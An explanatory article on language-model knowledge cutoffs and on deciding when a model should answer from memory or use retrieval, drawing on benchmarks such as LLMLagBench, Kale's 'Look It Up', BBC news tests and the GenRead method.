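# When a language model should answer from memory and when it should look things up

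## What a training cutoff does to a model's answers

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its developer trains it on an enormous quantity of text, adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to follow instructions. A model can answer a factual question from its weights alone, which is called answering from memory, or from parametric knowledge. Alternatively, software around the model can fetch text from a fixed collection or the live web and give it to the model along with the question, which is called retrieval. The better method depends on the question, and since 2022 much research has gone into automating the choice.

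A language model learns facts as a by-product of learning to predict text. "The capital of Mongolia is" is nearly always followed by "Ulaanbaatar", so training adjusts the weights to make that continuation more likely, and repetition strengthens the effect. The weights store the fact as a tendency to continue text in a certain way, with no source and usually no date.

A model's training text affects which years it writes about in the past tense. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and looked for the year at which the likeliest next word switched from "was" or "were" to "is", "are" or "will". In one open model, OLMo2-7B, they found a single direction in the model's internal activity that carries this information. When they copied its value from a prompt with a different year,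 the tense changed to match. The mechanism resembles the one models use to recall facts about a subject, with the year as the subject and the tense as the fact. OLMo2 was trained in two stages on different text, and the switch moved from 2022 to 2024 between them because the newer mix of text used tenses differently.

A model stops learning when training ends, because answering questions does not change its weights. To add newer facts to the weights, a developer has to train the model again, which is expensive and, as *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) points out, can damage what the model learned before. The knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing, and this date has already passed by the time the public can use the model. Claude Fable 5.1, which the AI company Anthropic released on 1 September 2026, has a cutoff of June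 2026, according to Anthropic's developer reference page *Claude Fable 5.1*, so it was two months behind on release. The programmer Willison's *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026) notes that the chatbot's standing instructions contain the same cutoff date. Anthropic has said it will not retire Fable 5.1 before 1 September 2027, and by then the model's memory will be fourteen months out of date. Upgrading does not always help, since Anthropic's overview of its models also lists June 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Fable 5.2.

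Retrieval can give a model information from after its cutoff without changing its weights. A search engine finds passages that match the question, and the software adds them to the prompt, which may then contain the answer. The new information is available only in that conversation. The simplest design skips retrieval and answers every question from memory. Retrieve-then-read fetches documents first and has the model answer from them. Generate-then-read has a model write a background document from memory and then answer from that. Routing, often called adaptive retrieval in the research literature, decides for each question whether to retrieve.

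### Why the cutoff is blurred

Developers do not agree on what a cutoff date marks. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* gives a single date for that model, 30 April 2026. Anthropic publishes two dates, one for the end of the training data and a "reliable" cutoff, up to which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". The two dates are the same for Fable 5.1, but the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 has a reliable cutoff of February 2025 and a training-data cutoff of July 2025. Anthropic's help page, *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, lists only the July date. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* suggests a likely reason for the gap. The public web text in the training mix stops at February, but the mix also includes private data from other companies and from data-labelling services, and some of that may well be newer.

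In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn that a stated cutoff may cover only pretraining, the long first phase on bulk text, while feedback that developers later collect from users adds a little newer information. This matters to them because a model cannot forecast an outcome that was in its training data. Their example is GPT-4o, which has an official cutoff of October 2023. When they asked it when Presidents Biden and Xi had met in 2023, it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. After they added a line to its instructions giving its cutoff as November 2023, it gave the date, 15 November. They admit that this is suggestive rather than conclusive, because newspapers were discussing the visit in October and the model could have guessed. The release date is the safe upper limit, because a model learns nothing new once its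 weights stop changing.

Even when a model's stated cutoff date is right, its training data on the months just before that date is sparse. People keep writing about an event for years, so a model whose data ends in June has only the first few weeks of writing about events in May. Anthropic's user tutorial *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* lists recent topics, along with rare and niche ones, as areas where a model's knowledge is limited.

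Old text in the training data can also make a model fit old versions of a page better than recent ones. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly copies of about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured the perplexity of several open models on them. Perplexity is a score for how improbable a text is according to a model, and it is low for text close to what the model trained on. The month with the lowest average perplexity is the model's "effective cutoff" for Wikipedia. For models trained on the Pile, an open dataset that includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times over, the method correctly gave March 2020. RedPajama, an open imitation of Meta's LLaMA, had a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia in its training data, but its effective cutoff was mid-2019.

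Cheng and colleagues could look for the cause because the training sets were open. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023. Many had come in through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose new releases contain a lot of old material, including copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. Developers run filters to remove duplicates, but the filters miss copies that differ only by white space or a citation number, so old versions accumulate while the official new copy typically appears once. One model, Falcon-RW, had no pages from wikipedia.org in its training data and still fitted the Wikipedia of about January 2020 best. Perplexity alone cannot establish whether single facts behave like whole pages, but if they do, a model may well state the 2019 version of a fact even when the 2023 version was also in its training data.

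When van Adrichem and colleagues repeated this measurement on newer models, the discrepancy was larger. The estimate for Llama 3.1-8B, which has training data up to December 2023, was May 2019. Across 13 models, the perplexity estimate missed the training cutoff by 2.7 years on average, and the verb-tense test missed it by about ten months. The two methods measure different things. Perplexity identifies the version of Wikipedia that the weights fit best, while the tense test identifies the point where the training text starts to describe events as present or future.

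For somebody who wants answers, the more useful test is to ask questions. LLMLagBench consists of 1,713 of them, about seven for each week from 2021 to 2025, on news that nobody could have predicted, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues had a model draft candidates from news articles and chose among them by hand. A second run of the same model marks each answer from 0 to 2 against a reference answer, and on a sample of 500 questions its marks agreed closely with those of two human annotators. An algorithm then goes through the marks in date order and finds the points at which the average drops. There can be more than one. These are some of their results:

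| Model | Developer's cutoff | Cutoff the model gives when asked | Measured drops | Refusals after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 | 96% |
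| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |

The result for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, is worrying. Its average mark falls from 0.72 to 0.19 ten months before the official cutoff, yet it still attempted about two thirds of the later questions, even though the prompt told every model to write "I don't know" where appropriate. High refusal rates are better for users but make the scores harder to interpret, because a model trained to decline questions about anything after its official cutoff will score near zero on them regardless of what its weights contain.

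The double drops are harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4 averages 1.25 up to February 2023, then 0.93, then 0.05 after December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such drops may correspond to separate phases of training, but that seems doubtful for the early one. At least eleven of their models, from nine companies, have their first drop between 19 and 26 February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have ended a training phase in the same week. A better guess is that something in the questions or in the public web data affected all of these models.

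The measured date also depends on the kind of fact. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on American financial data, such as the inflation rate for a given month or a company's closing share price, mostly with four candidate values to choose from. GPT-5's knowledge ended in the third quarter of 2024, matching its stated cutoff of September 2024. Llama 3.3 70B fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, ten quarters before its stated cutoff and two years before the later of its two drops in LLMLagBench. A plausible explanation is that big news stories are repeated all over the web, unlike a given month's oil price. Llama also did poorly on these questions throughout, getting 43% right where guessing gets about 27%, so there was little drop to locate. A model is better described as having a range of cutoffs, with the published date somewhere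 near the late end.

### Four reasons a fact can be missing

A model's weights contain nothing about a fact newer than its training cutoff. When asked about such a fact, the model can decline, search or make something up.

A fact that has changed is riskier, because the model has an answer that used to be right. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly, whether factory workers with a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre needed any intervention. The model relied on older, laxer American thresholds, with no mention that 15 had become the European Union's limit in February 2024 or that its information might be out of date. A question like that contains no sign that the date matters, so a system that searches only when it sees words such as "latest" or "current" would miss the outdated answer.

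A model lacks other facts because they were too obscure to learn. The birthplace of a minor nineteenth-century painter is a fact far older than any cutoff, but if it appears in only two documents out of billions, the model may not learn it well enough to recall it.

Finally, a model can fail to recall something it has learned. In tests by Qian and colleagues, GPT-5 chose the option that it did not know Intel's closing price for January 2021, but its best guess, 55.51 dollars, was correct. One correct guess could be luck, but across all the facts GPT-5 said it did not know, it picked the right value 75% of the time for those within its measured period of knowledge and 33% of the time for those after it. Recognising a number among four is easier than producing it unaided, so GPT-5 could probably state a smaller share of these facts in ordinary conversation. A search would also supply them,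 but a different prompt, or having the model first write down what it can about the subject, may work with fewer resources.

### When a search is worth its cost

Let p(memory) be the chance that an answer from memory is right at the moment of asking, and p(search) the chance that it is right after a search. Let V be how much more a right answer is worth than a wrong one, and C what the search costs in money and delay, in the same units. Then the rule is to search when

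(p(search) − p(memory)) × V > C

A search can fail because the engine finds nothing useful, the page is old, or the model misreads it. If the model is less likely to answer correctly after searching than from memory, searching does harm even when it takes no extra time or money.

An example with invented, purely illustrative numbers shows how much time matters. Suppose a model knows who held some office at its cutoff with probability 0.98, and that such offices change hands every four years on average. If a change is equally likely at any moment, the chance that there has been none after t years is e^(−t/4). Eighteen months after the cutoff, the chance that the model's answer is still right is

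0.98 × e^(−0.375) ≈ 0.67

If an answer after a search is right 90% of the time, searching raises the chance of a right answer about the officeholder from 67% to 90%. For a settled fact that the model also knows with probability 0.98, such as the year a treaty was signed, searching lowers the chance from 98% to 90%, assuming that the model accepts whatever it finds.

By the same arithmetic, memory is the better source for the officeholder until about four months after the cutoff if searching carries no penalty, and until nearly seven months if the penalty is a twentieth of the value of a right answer. A model released two months after its cutoff, as Fable 5.1 was, would have a 0.94 chance of answering such questions correctly at release, higher than the search engine's, and a 0.73 chance fourteen months after the cutoff. Real turnover is less even than the formula assumes. An American president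 is very unlikely to leave in a given month of the term and quite likely to leave on one particular day in January, so a system that accounted for the calendar would beat the formula.

A system over-searches when it retrieves even though retrieval cannot improve the answer, as with the treaty, and under-searches when it fails to retrieve even though retrieval would improve the answer, as with the officeholder after eighteen months. Reducing one error tends to increase the other, unless the system gets better at estimating p(memory).

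That estimate is hard to make. The natural source is the model's own confidence, which is useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right. Of the answers given with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. The financial tests by Qian and colleagues used a cruder measure, in which the model marked each fact as known or unknown, and the results varied a lot by model. GPT-5 marked 38% of the facts as known. It was right on 95% of those and on 61% of the rest. With a search engine that is right 90% of the time, searching whenever GPT-5 marks a fact as unknown would be a decent policy, though many of the searches would return something it could have picked out anyway. The much smaller Qwen3-8B marked 71% as known and was right on 38% of those, so the same policy would search far too rarely. The wording of the prompt also affects these responses. When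 the prompt asked for a prediction and told GPT-5 to assume that today was a date just before the event, the share of answers in which it marked the outcome as already known fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy barely changed.

Better calibration during training cannot fix the problem of answers going out of date. The 0.98 in the example could be perfectly calibrated on the day of the cutoff. Eighteen months later, the unchanged weights produce the same confidence for the same question, and the model is overconfident by 31 points. Putting today's date in the prompt may help a model work out that an answer is likely to be old, but it may have little effect on what the model recalls from its weights. When van Adrichem and colleagues stated a different current year in the prompt, models repeated that year when asked for it in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by their verb tenses changed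 to match in only 1.7%. These experiments used small models, and results for verb tense may not carry over to facts such as the name of a finance minister. Even so, a system that relies on confidence to decide when to look things up also needs a separate estimate of how quickly the answer to a given question tends to change.

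## Chatbots that had web search and answered from memory, 2025 and 2026

On 3 January 2026 the United States attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours Brian Barrett, the executive editor of the magazine Wired, asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and attributed the confusion to sensational headlines and social media. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, answered that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025" and that claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation. The cognitive scientist Marcus, whom Barrett had asked for comment, wrote in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake. No model's training data could have included a raid from the same day, so a correct account almost certainly came from a search.

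Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" because the version of ChatGPT it used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism disagreed in the Columbia Journalism Review article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). When the Tow Center gave ChatGPT the same prompt on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the answers probably differed because ChatGPT searched the second time. The Tow Center blamed inconsistent routing and called it a product defect, since OpenAI advertises that ChatGPT will choose to search depending on the question.

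Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after Barrett, found the problem gone, and supposed that OpenAI had already patched it, whereas the Tow Center saw an erratic system. The evidence doesn't show which is right, because chatbots vary from one run to the next and nobody reported asking the question repeatedly on the first morning. A repair made within hours could hardly have involved retraining, so it would probably have changed when ChatGPT searched or what instructions it received. Either way, the Tow Center is right on the main point that the cutoff explains why the model remembered nothing about the raid, but not why a product with a search engine failed to use it.

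Jesse Dwyer, a Perplexity spokesman, told Wired that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and had therefore spent less computation on it. If so, the mistake started with a separate filter rather than with a model overrating its own knowledge. The answer could then have come from a weaker model's memory or from old web pages.

It is also hard to decide whether the Maduro question needs a search. The training data of a model with a September 2024 cutoff includes years of text in which Maduro is in office and none in which American soldiers seize him, so the model has good grounds to reject the claim, and on almost any other day it would have been right. But people are much more likely to ask about a president's capture on the day it happens than on a day when it doesn't, so a question that assumes a startling event is some evidence that the event took place. A system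 that relies only on the model's confidence will miss this evidence. It would do better to treat a surprising premise as a reason to search.

### How much chatbots differ

AI companies do not fully disclose how their routing works, although some publish the written search rules they give their models. Outsiders can still count searches. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) tested several chatbots' models on the same 1,000 user prompts and found that GPT searched for 140 of them and Claude for 825. On at least 685 prompts, Claude searched and GPT did not. These totals do not show which model was closer to the right number, because that depends on how many of the prompts needed a search. In records of real conversations, the share of ChatGPT prompts that led to a search rose steadily, and it was higher for travel than for health. Results from 2025 may therefore understate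 how often today's chatbots search.

*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested how well five commercial models decide when to search, using questions for which the right choice was known in advance. The models should have been able to answer some from memory, and the rest were about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, after their cutoffs. Each model answered with and without its vendor's search tools. On the news questions, a model gained credit for acting on its lack of information, for example by searching and then answering correctly, and lost credit for ignoring it. On the older questions, it gained credit for answering correctly without a search and lost credit for searching needlessly or declining to answer. The paper warns that part of what looks like self-knowledge is sensitivity to wording. A model that searches whenever it sees "latest" would do well on many news questions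 without assessing what it knows.

### Old facts and changed facts

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) reports a test with the same basic division. The November 2025 version covered two small models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and a revision in August 2026 added the larger GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model used its own company's search tool.

The first set has 783 questions about fixed facts from before the models' cutoffs, such as who presided over India's Constituent Assembly between June 1947 and December 1948. Kale started from 1,248 existing questions about dated facts and removed duplicates, ambiguous questions and questions that took several steps to answer. Each model answered every question once with search off and once with search available, and gave its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. The prompt did not encourage searching, and models could search at most twice per question.

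For the second set, Kale rewrote some of these questions in the present tense and kept 288 whose answers had changed since the cutoffs. In one, the models had to name the finance minister of South Sudan. The models could always search when answering this set. In both sets, an answer counted as right only if it matched the reference answer or a listed variant.

| Model | Old facts, from memory | Old facts, search available | Changed facts, search available | Changed facts with no search made |
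|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 68.4% | 36 of 288 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 60.8% | 26 of 288 |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 71.4% | 23 of 288 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 18 of 288 |

Kale dates all the experiments to August 2026, but the accuracy figures for the two small models match those in the 2025 version to three decimal places. Scores that depend on the live web would be very unlikely to repeat so exactly, so those results probably date from 2025.

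Haiku could recall only two fifths of the old facts, although these questions were meant to need no search. Searching only for recent information would have lowered Haiku's score on them by 33 percentage points.

Haiku searched for 681 of the 783, with these results:

| | Right with search | Wrong with search |
|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 210 | 33 |
| Wrong from memory | 295 | 143 |

Searching corrected 295 answers and made 33 correct ones wrong, raising accuracy on these 681 questions from 36% to 74%. Haiku did not search for the other 102, and its overall score implies that it could answer about 81 of them (79%) from memory, compared with 36% of the questions it searched for. Its decisions about when to search therefore reflected what it knew to a useful degree.

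They also erred heavily on the side of searching. In 243 cases the answer from memory was already right, so the search could only confirm it or make it wrong. The opposite error, answering wrongly without searching, occurred on about 21 questions. More searching would have helped Haiku little. If it had searched for all of the remaining 102 questions, and searching had worked as well there as elsewhere, it would have corrected about 14 answers and spoiled about 11, for a net gain of three.

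With perfect routing, Haiku would have searched only when its memory was wrong. It would have searched for about 459 questions instead of 681, and its accuracy would have been about 81% instead of 75%. About 150 answers would still have been wrong because searching did not fix them.

This kind of calculation works only with Haiku's counts. The 2025 version swapped the tables for Haiku and GPT-5-mini, and in the revision the counts for the other three models don't fit their accuracy scores. To match its score, GPT-5 would have needed to answer 354 questions correctly from memory, but there were only 128 questions for which it didn't search.

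Kale also reports that accuracy on the old facts was highest when a model made no search and lowest when it made two, and takes this as a sign that unnecessary searching can do harm. The 33 spoiled answers show that it can, but most of the pattern probably comes from differences in how hard the questions were. Models skip the search when a question is easy for them and search again when the first search has not helped. Haiku searched twice on 57 questions and got 35% of them right, but it had already had trouble with those questions.

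### Searches that were made and failed

Every answer the chatbots gave about the changed facts without searching was wrong. They skipped the search on 6% to 12.5% of these questions, even though the present tense and words such as "currently" made the need for one fairly clear. These missed searches account for 36 of GPT-5-mini's 91 wrong answers and 18 of Sonnet 4.6's about 97. All the other wrong answers came after at least one search.

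To find out why, two annotators reviewed samples of the failures and assigned each to the earliest stage that could explain it. For the two small models on changed facts, they attributed 39% to 45% of the failures to bad search queries and 45% to 48% to outdated or inadequate sources. In the remaining 11% to 13%, the model had found the right information but not used it properly. One bad query came from a question about an old fact, who ran the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016. The model searched for "OKF CEO" and named a later chief executive. Another model, asked where the latest Summer Olympics took place, found a list that included Paris in 2024 but still answered Tokyo.

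Kale compared the built-in tools with a simple alternative that always searches Google, has the same model summarise the titles and snippets of the top two results, and then has the model answer from that summary. This retrieve-then-read system scored between 85% and 91% on the changed facts, at least 19 points above every built-in tool. Part of the advantage comes from never skipping a search. GPT-5-mini was right 78% of the time when it did search, so searching every time with that accuracy would have closed about half of its gap. By the same calculation, Haiku would have closed only a quarter of its gap. The rest has to come from better queries or better results, and the comparison cannot separate the two because the search engines differed.

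Kale claims that access to search makes a model's stated confidence less reliable. He measured this with expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. With search available, the error rose from 0.10 to 0.27 for GPT-5-mini, from 0.14 to 0.26 for Haiku, from 0.10 to 0.17 for GPT-5 and from 0.08 to 0.21 for Sonnet 4.6. Kale attributes the increase to the models becoming systematically overconfident.

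That explanation does not fit the accuracy scores. GPT-5-mini got 15.4% of the old facts wrong with search available. If it had claimed complete certainty every time, its calibration error would have been 0.154, the most that overconfidence alone could produce. For the error to reach 0.27, the model would also have to give many correct answers with low confidence, or the two scores would have to come from different sets of answers. The other three models have the same problem, though for Haiku the discrepancy is very small. Building a routing system on the assumption that search inflates confidence would be unwise until somebody repeats the measurement.

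Kale's cost figures are also incomplete. Both companies charged a cent per search, so Haiku's 295 corrections cost about 2.5 cents each, but that excludes the cost of processing the search results. The cost tables in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) suggest that this can matter much more than the search fee. Claude Opus 4.6 took in about 16,000 tokens in one set of runs, for a total of 40 cents, and 5.4 million in another, for about 29 dollars. The larger count must include retrieved text. A company that answers billions of questions has a strong reason to skip searches that probably won't help.

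### Same-day news in six languages

Questions about news from the past few hours almost always need a search, so they are useful for studying how answers fail after a model has decided to search. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected the top stories from six regional BBC services every day from 9 to 22 February 2026. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote 25 questions a day for each service, in that service's language, for a total of 2,100. Each question asked for a detail such as a figure, a place or a quotation, and had five options, of which the wrong ones were plausible near misses. Six models answered in parallel with their own web search switched on.

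Suzgun and colleagues gave four models a second test. They changed a detail in some of the American and Canadian questions so that the questions rested on a false premise, and added a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer".

| Model | All six services | Hindi service | False-premise questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 90.0% | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 86.0% | 70% |
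| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 88.0% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.4% | 82.0% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 75.4% | 19% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.0% | 54.6% | not tested |

The scores in the first column are very good for news that was mostly less than a day old, but the question format inflates them. With search switched off, the models still got 51% to 61% of the American and Canadian questions right, where guessing would give 20%. Many stories concern people and disputes already covered in a model's training data, and the options narrow the possible answers further. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options from one day's questions in April, average accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%. The questions also stated the day's date and came from a prominent news organisation whose stories other outlets tend to cover, so accuracy is probably lower for vague questions about local news.

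Three language models then sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause, by majority vote. All three agreed on only 54.5% of them, so the proportions are approximate. The largest category, at 39%, is failure to retrieve anything useful. It includes both unsuccessful searches and cases where the chatbot retrieved nothing at all, so it does not show how often a chatbot failed to search.

In another 33%, the model found a source on the right subject with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article said Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but models answered from English-language shipping sources that gave 10% to 12%. Whether that is an error depends on what the user wanted. The benchmark treats the BBC article as correct, but the other figure might have been just as useful to someone asking how many sailors are Indian. An answer citing a respectable source would still have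 misled a reader who wanted to check what the article reported.

Misreading a correct source accounts for only 3% of the errors. In 8% of errors, the model had the evidence but overrode it with its own reasoning or prior beliefs. For Gemini 3 Pro, the share was 21%. In these cases, a system can search, find the right document and still answer partly from memory. The classifiers attributed only 2% of errors to outdated information or confused dates, but Suzgun and colleagues think this figure is too low, because many mistakes about dates were counted in the category of sources with different details.

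Every model did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other five services. The models wrote fluent Hindi but cited English Wikipedia more often than any other source for Hindi questions. Some of the gap has other causes. BBC Hindi carries more local news, which was harder in every language, and all the queries came from servers in the United States, which may have moved English pages higher in the search results.

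Newer models have related trouble when a question needs sources in several languages. *CocoonBench* (2026) tests this with longer searches, in which a model has to piece an answer together from linked pages. In 81% of its classifiable errors, Claude Opus 4.8 failed before it had covered the languages the question required. GPT-5.6 Sol more often got that far, and 39% of its errors came at the later stage of recovering the chain of evidence. Few errors came after a model had come across the answer, and the highest share was 7%, for Kimi K3. These tasks are much harder than questions about the day's news, but they point to the same weakness in finding the right page.

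The false-premise questions show what can happen when the user's question contains a mistake. One question described all nine people missing after an avalanche near Lake Tahoe as dead and asked who the six survivors were. The BBC's article gave the make-up of the nine victims, and one of the answer options used that description for the survivors. GPT-5 accepted the false detail in 64% of such questions and scored 19%, barely above the 17% expected from guessing. The questions were deliberately difficult, about 100 per model and all in English, so the results do not measure how often ordinary users are misled.

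Training ChatGPT to trust users more would have helped in the Maduro case, where it rejected a true premise in January, but it would also make the model more likely to invent survivors of an avalanche, so it is not a good fix. The system has to check the premise as well as look for the answer, and a system that is good at one is not always good at the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 spotted 78% of the false premises but chose the right option only 46% of the time. Grok 4 spotted 59% and chose the right option 70% of the time, often because its search returned the correct facts even when it had not detected the false premise.

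## GenRead, 2022: a model writes the documents it then reads

When chatbots searched and still got the answer wrong, the page they found was usually the problem. *Generate Rather Than Retrieve* (Yu, Iter and colleagues, 2022) introduced generate-then-read, which avoids bad search results by having a model write the page itself. On two of three standard sets of questions, the paper's system, GenRead, beat a leading system that searched Wikipedia.

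GenRead's scores are dated, since they come from InstructGPT, a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model from before ChatGPT. But the reasons the method worked still matter, because many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which has much the same effect.

### From question to document to answer

The simplest version of GenRead prompts the same model twice, without giving it any example questions. The first prompt asks it to write a background document for answering the question. The second includes that document and asks the model to answer from it.

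Yu and colleagues scored answers by exact match, the percentage that are identical to a listed answer, ignoring small differences in formatting. When InstructGPT wrote a paragraph before answering, its score rose from 20.9 to 28.0 on Natural Questions (real Google queries), from 18.6 to 24.6 on WebQuestions (questions from Google's search suggestions), and from 57.5 to 59.0 on TriviaQA (quiz questions). They reported an average gain of 6.9 points, but the average across these three datasets is 4.9. When the model read a page from Google instead of its own paragraph, it scored 28.8, 20.4 and 58.8 on the same datasets.

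The stronger version has ten documents and a separate, smaller reader model. Ten documents are more likely to include the answer than one, but only if they differ, and a model that gets the same prompt ten times tends to repeat itself, even when it picks its words partly at random. Yu and colleagues got more variety by changing the examples in the prompt:

1. They obtained one document for each question in a training set, either from the model or from Wikipedia.
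2. GPT-3 converted each question and its document into a list of 12,288 numbers, and a standard clustering algorithm sorted the pairs into as many groups as the number of documents they wanted.
3. For a new question, they put five pairs from one group into the prompt as examples and had the model write a document in the same manner. They repeated this for every group.

Clustering forms the groups without anyone deciding what each one stands for. It raised exact match by 2.2 points on average over random word choice. Drawing the five examples from the whole training set rather than from a single group gave about half of that gain, so much of the benefit seems to come simply from having examples in the prompt.

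The reader, Fusion-in-Decoder, processes the question with each passage separately, then uses all the passages to write the answer. Yu and colleagues trained it on each dataset's training questions.

| Source of passages | Reader's parameters | Passages | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, published baseline | 770 million | 100 | 67.6 | 50.5 | 51.4 |
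| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 10 | 66.3 | 50.8 | 50.1 |
| Google | 3 billion | 10 | 70.1 | 53.6 | 45.0 |
| GenRead, random word choice | 3 billion | 10 | 69.6 | 52.6 | 42.6 |
| GenRead, clustering | 3 billion | 10 | 71.6 | 54.4 | 45.6 |

GenRead's scores of 71.6 and 54.4 beat the published baseline by 4.0 and 3.9 points. GenRead used a larger reader and the baseline used ten times as many passages, so the comparison is slightly imperfect. With the same reader and ten passages each, GenRead led by 5.3 and 3.6 points.

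GenRead scored lower than the retrieval system on Natural Questions, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to outdated answers in the dataset. Those answers came from the 2018 version of Wikipedia, and the correct answers to roughly one question in six change over time. For example, the dataset lists eleven casinos in Atlantic City. The retrieval system read the old Wikipedia, answered eleven and was marked correct, while GenRead gave the newer figure, nine, and was marked wrong. Google's low score on the same questions supports this explanation. Retrieval produced stale answers here because the document collection was less up to date than the model's memory.

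By Yu and colleagues' estimates, writing ten passages also took about 3,000 times as much computation as fetching ten from an index of Wikipedia. Building the index required a large one-off computation, but after about 2,400 questions retrieval would have used less computation in total than generation.

### Why writing first helps

The best argument for relying on a model's memory instead of looking things up is that the model often has the fact stored but fails to produce it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could usually supply it after reading the text that precedes it in the article. They counted it as known if the model could usually answer four differently worded questions about it. Two of those questions reversed the fact, for example by asking which band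 first played at a certain club instead of where Oasis first played.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning first, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. With reasoning, the failures fell to 11% or 12%. The criteria exaggerate the gap between storage and recall, because a fact counts as stored if the model succeeds at either of two tasks, but as known only if it passes all four questions. Still, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models of this kind had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those they had not stored, so it seems to work mainly by helping models find what they have stored. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that do not change, so their results don't show that the stored answers are current.

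Yu and colleagues suggest that writing a document helps because it resembles the model's training task of continuing ordinary text. In *Thinking to Recall* (2026), Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues compared the same models with reasoning on and off and found two more specific causes. One is extra computation. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length, accuracy on one set of factual questions still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Adding more filler helped only up to a point.

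The other cause is that recalling related facts helps the model recall the one it needs. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and put the rest in a prompt with reasoning switched off. This short list of facts provided most of the benefit of reasoning, measured by how often at least one of several attempts was right. A GenRead document probably helps in both ways, by giving the model more tokens to compute with and by supplying related facts.

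A passage the model writes can also suit the question better than a retrieved one. Retrieval systems of this kind cut articles into pieces of about 100 words and compare a numerical summary of each piece with a separate summary of the question. A model writing a passage can use the whole question as it chooses each word. When asked which city had Zeus as its patron god, the retrieval system found a passage that mentioned the Olympic Games at "the sanctuary of Zeus at Olympia", so a reader would have to infer the answer. InstructGPT wrote that Zeus was the patron god of the city of Olympia.

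On TriviaQA, the first passage the model wrote contained an accepted answer 69.6% of the time, compared with 53.2% for the first retrieved passage. The advantage shrinks as passages are added, because written passages overlap more than retrieved ones. On Natural Questions, GenRead led 48.0% to 44.6% with one passage but trailed 70.9% to 74.5% with ten.

### How the method writes a stale document

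Yu and colleagues acknowledge two limits. A retrieval system can take in new information by swapping its documents, whereas GenRead would probably need some retraining. The documents GenRead writes can also contain invented facts. In one passage, Will Byers dies in the first episode of the television series *Stranger Things*, although he actually survives, and the model that read it repeated the mistake.

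A single passage written by a model often contains invented facts. In *Merging Generated and Retrieved Knowledge for Open-Domain QA* (2023), Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues checked 100 of the passages that InstructGPT had written for Natural Questions. They found a plausible answer in 94 of them, but 51% of those answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues found the same danger in newer models, whose final answers were much more likely to be wrong when the reasoning contained an invented fact. Choosing reasoning without invented facts improved accuracy, but they used a model with web search to check the facts, so a system that did the same would still need to search.

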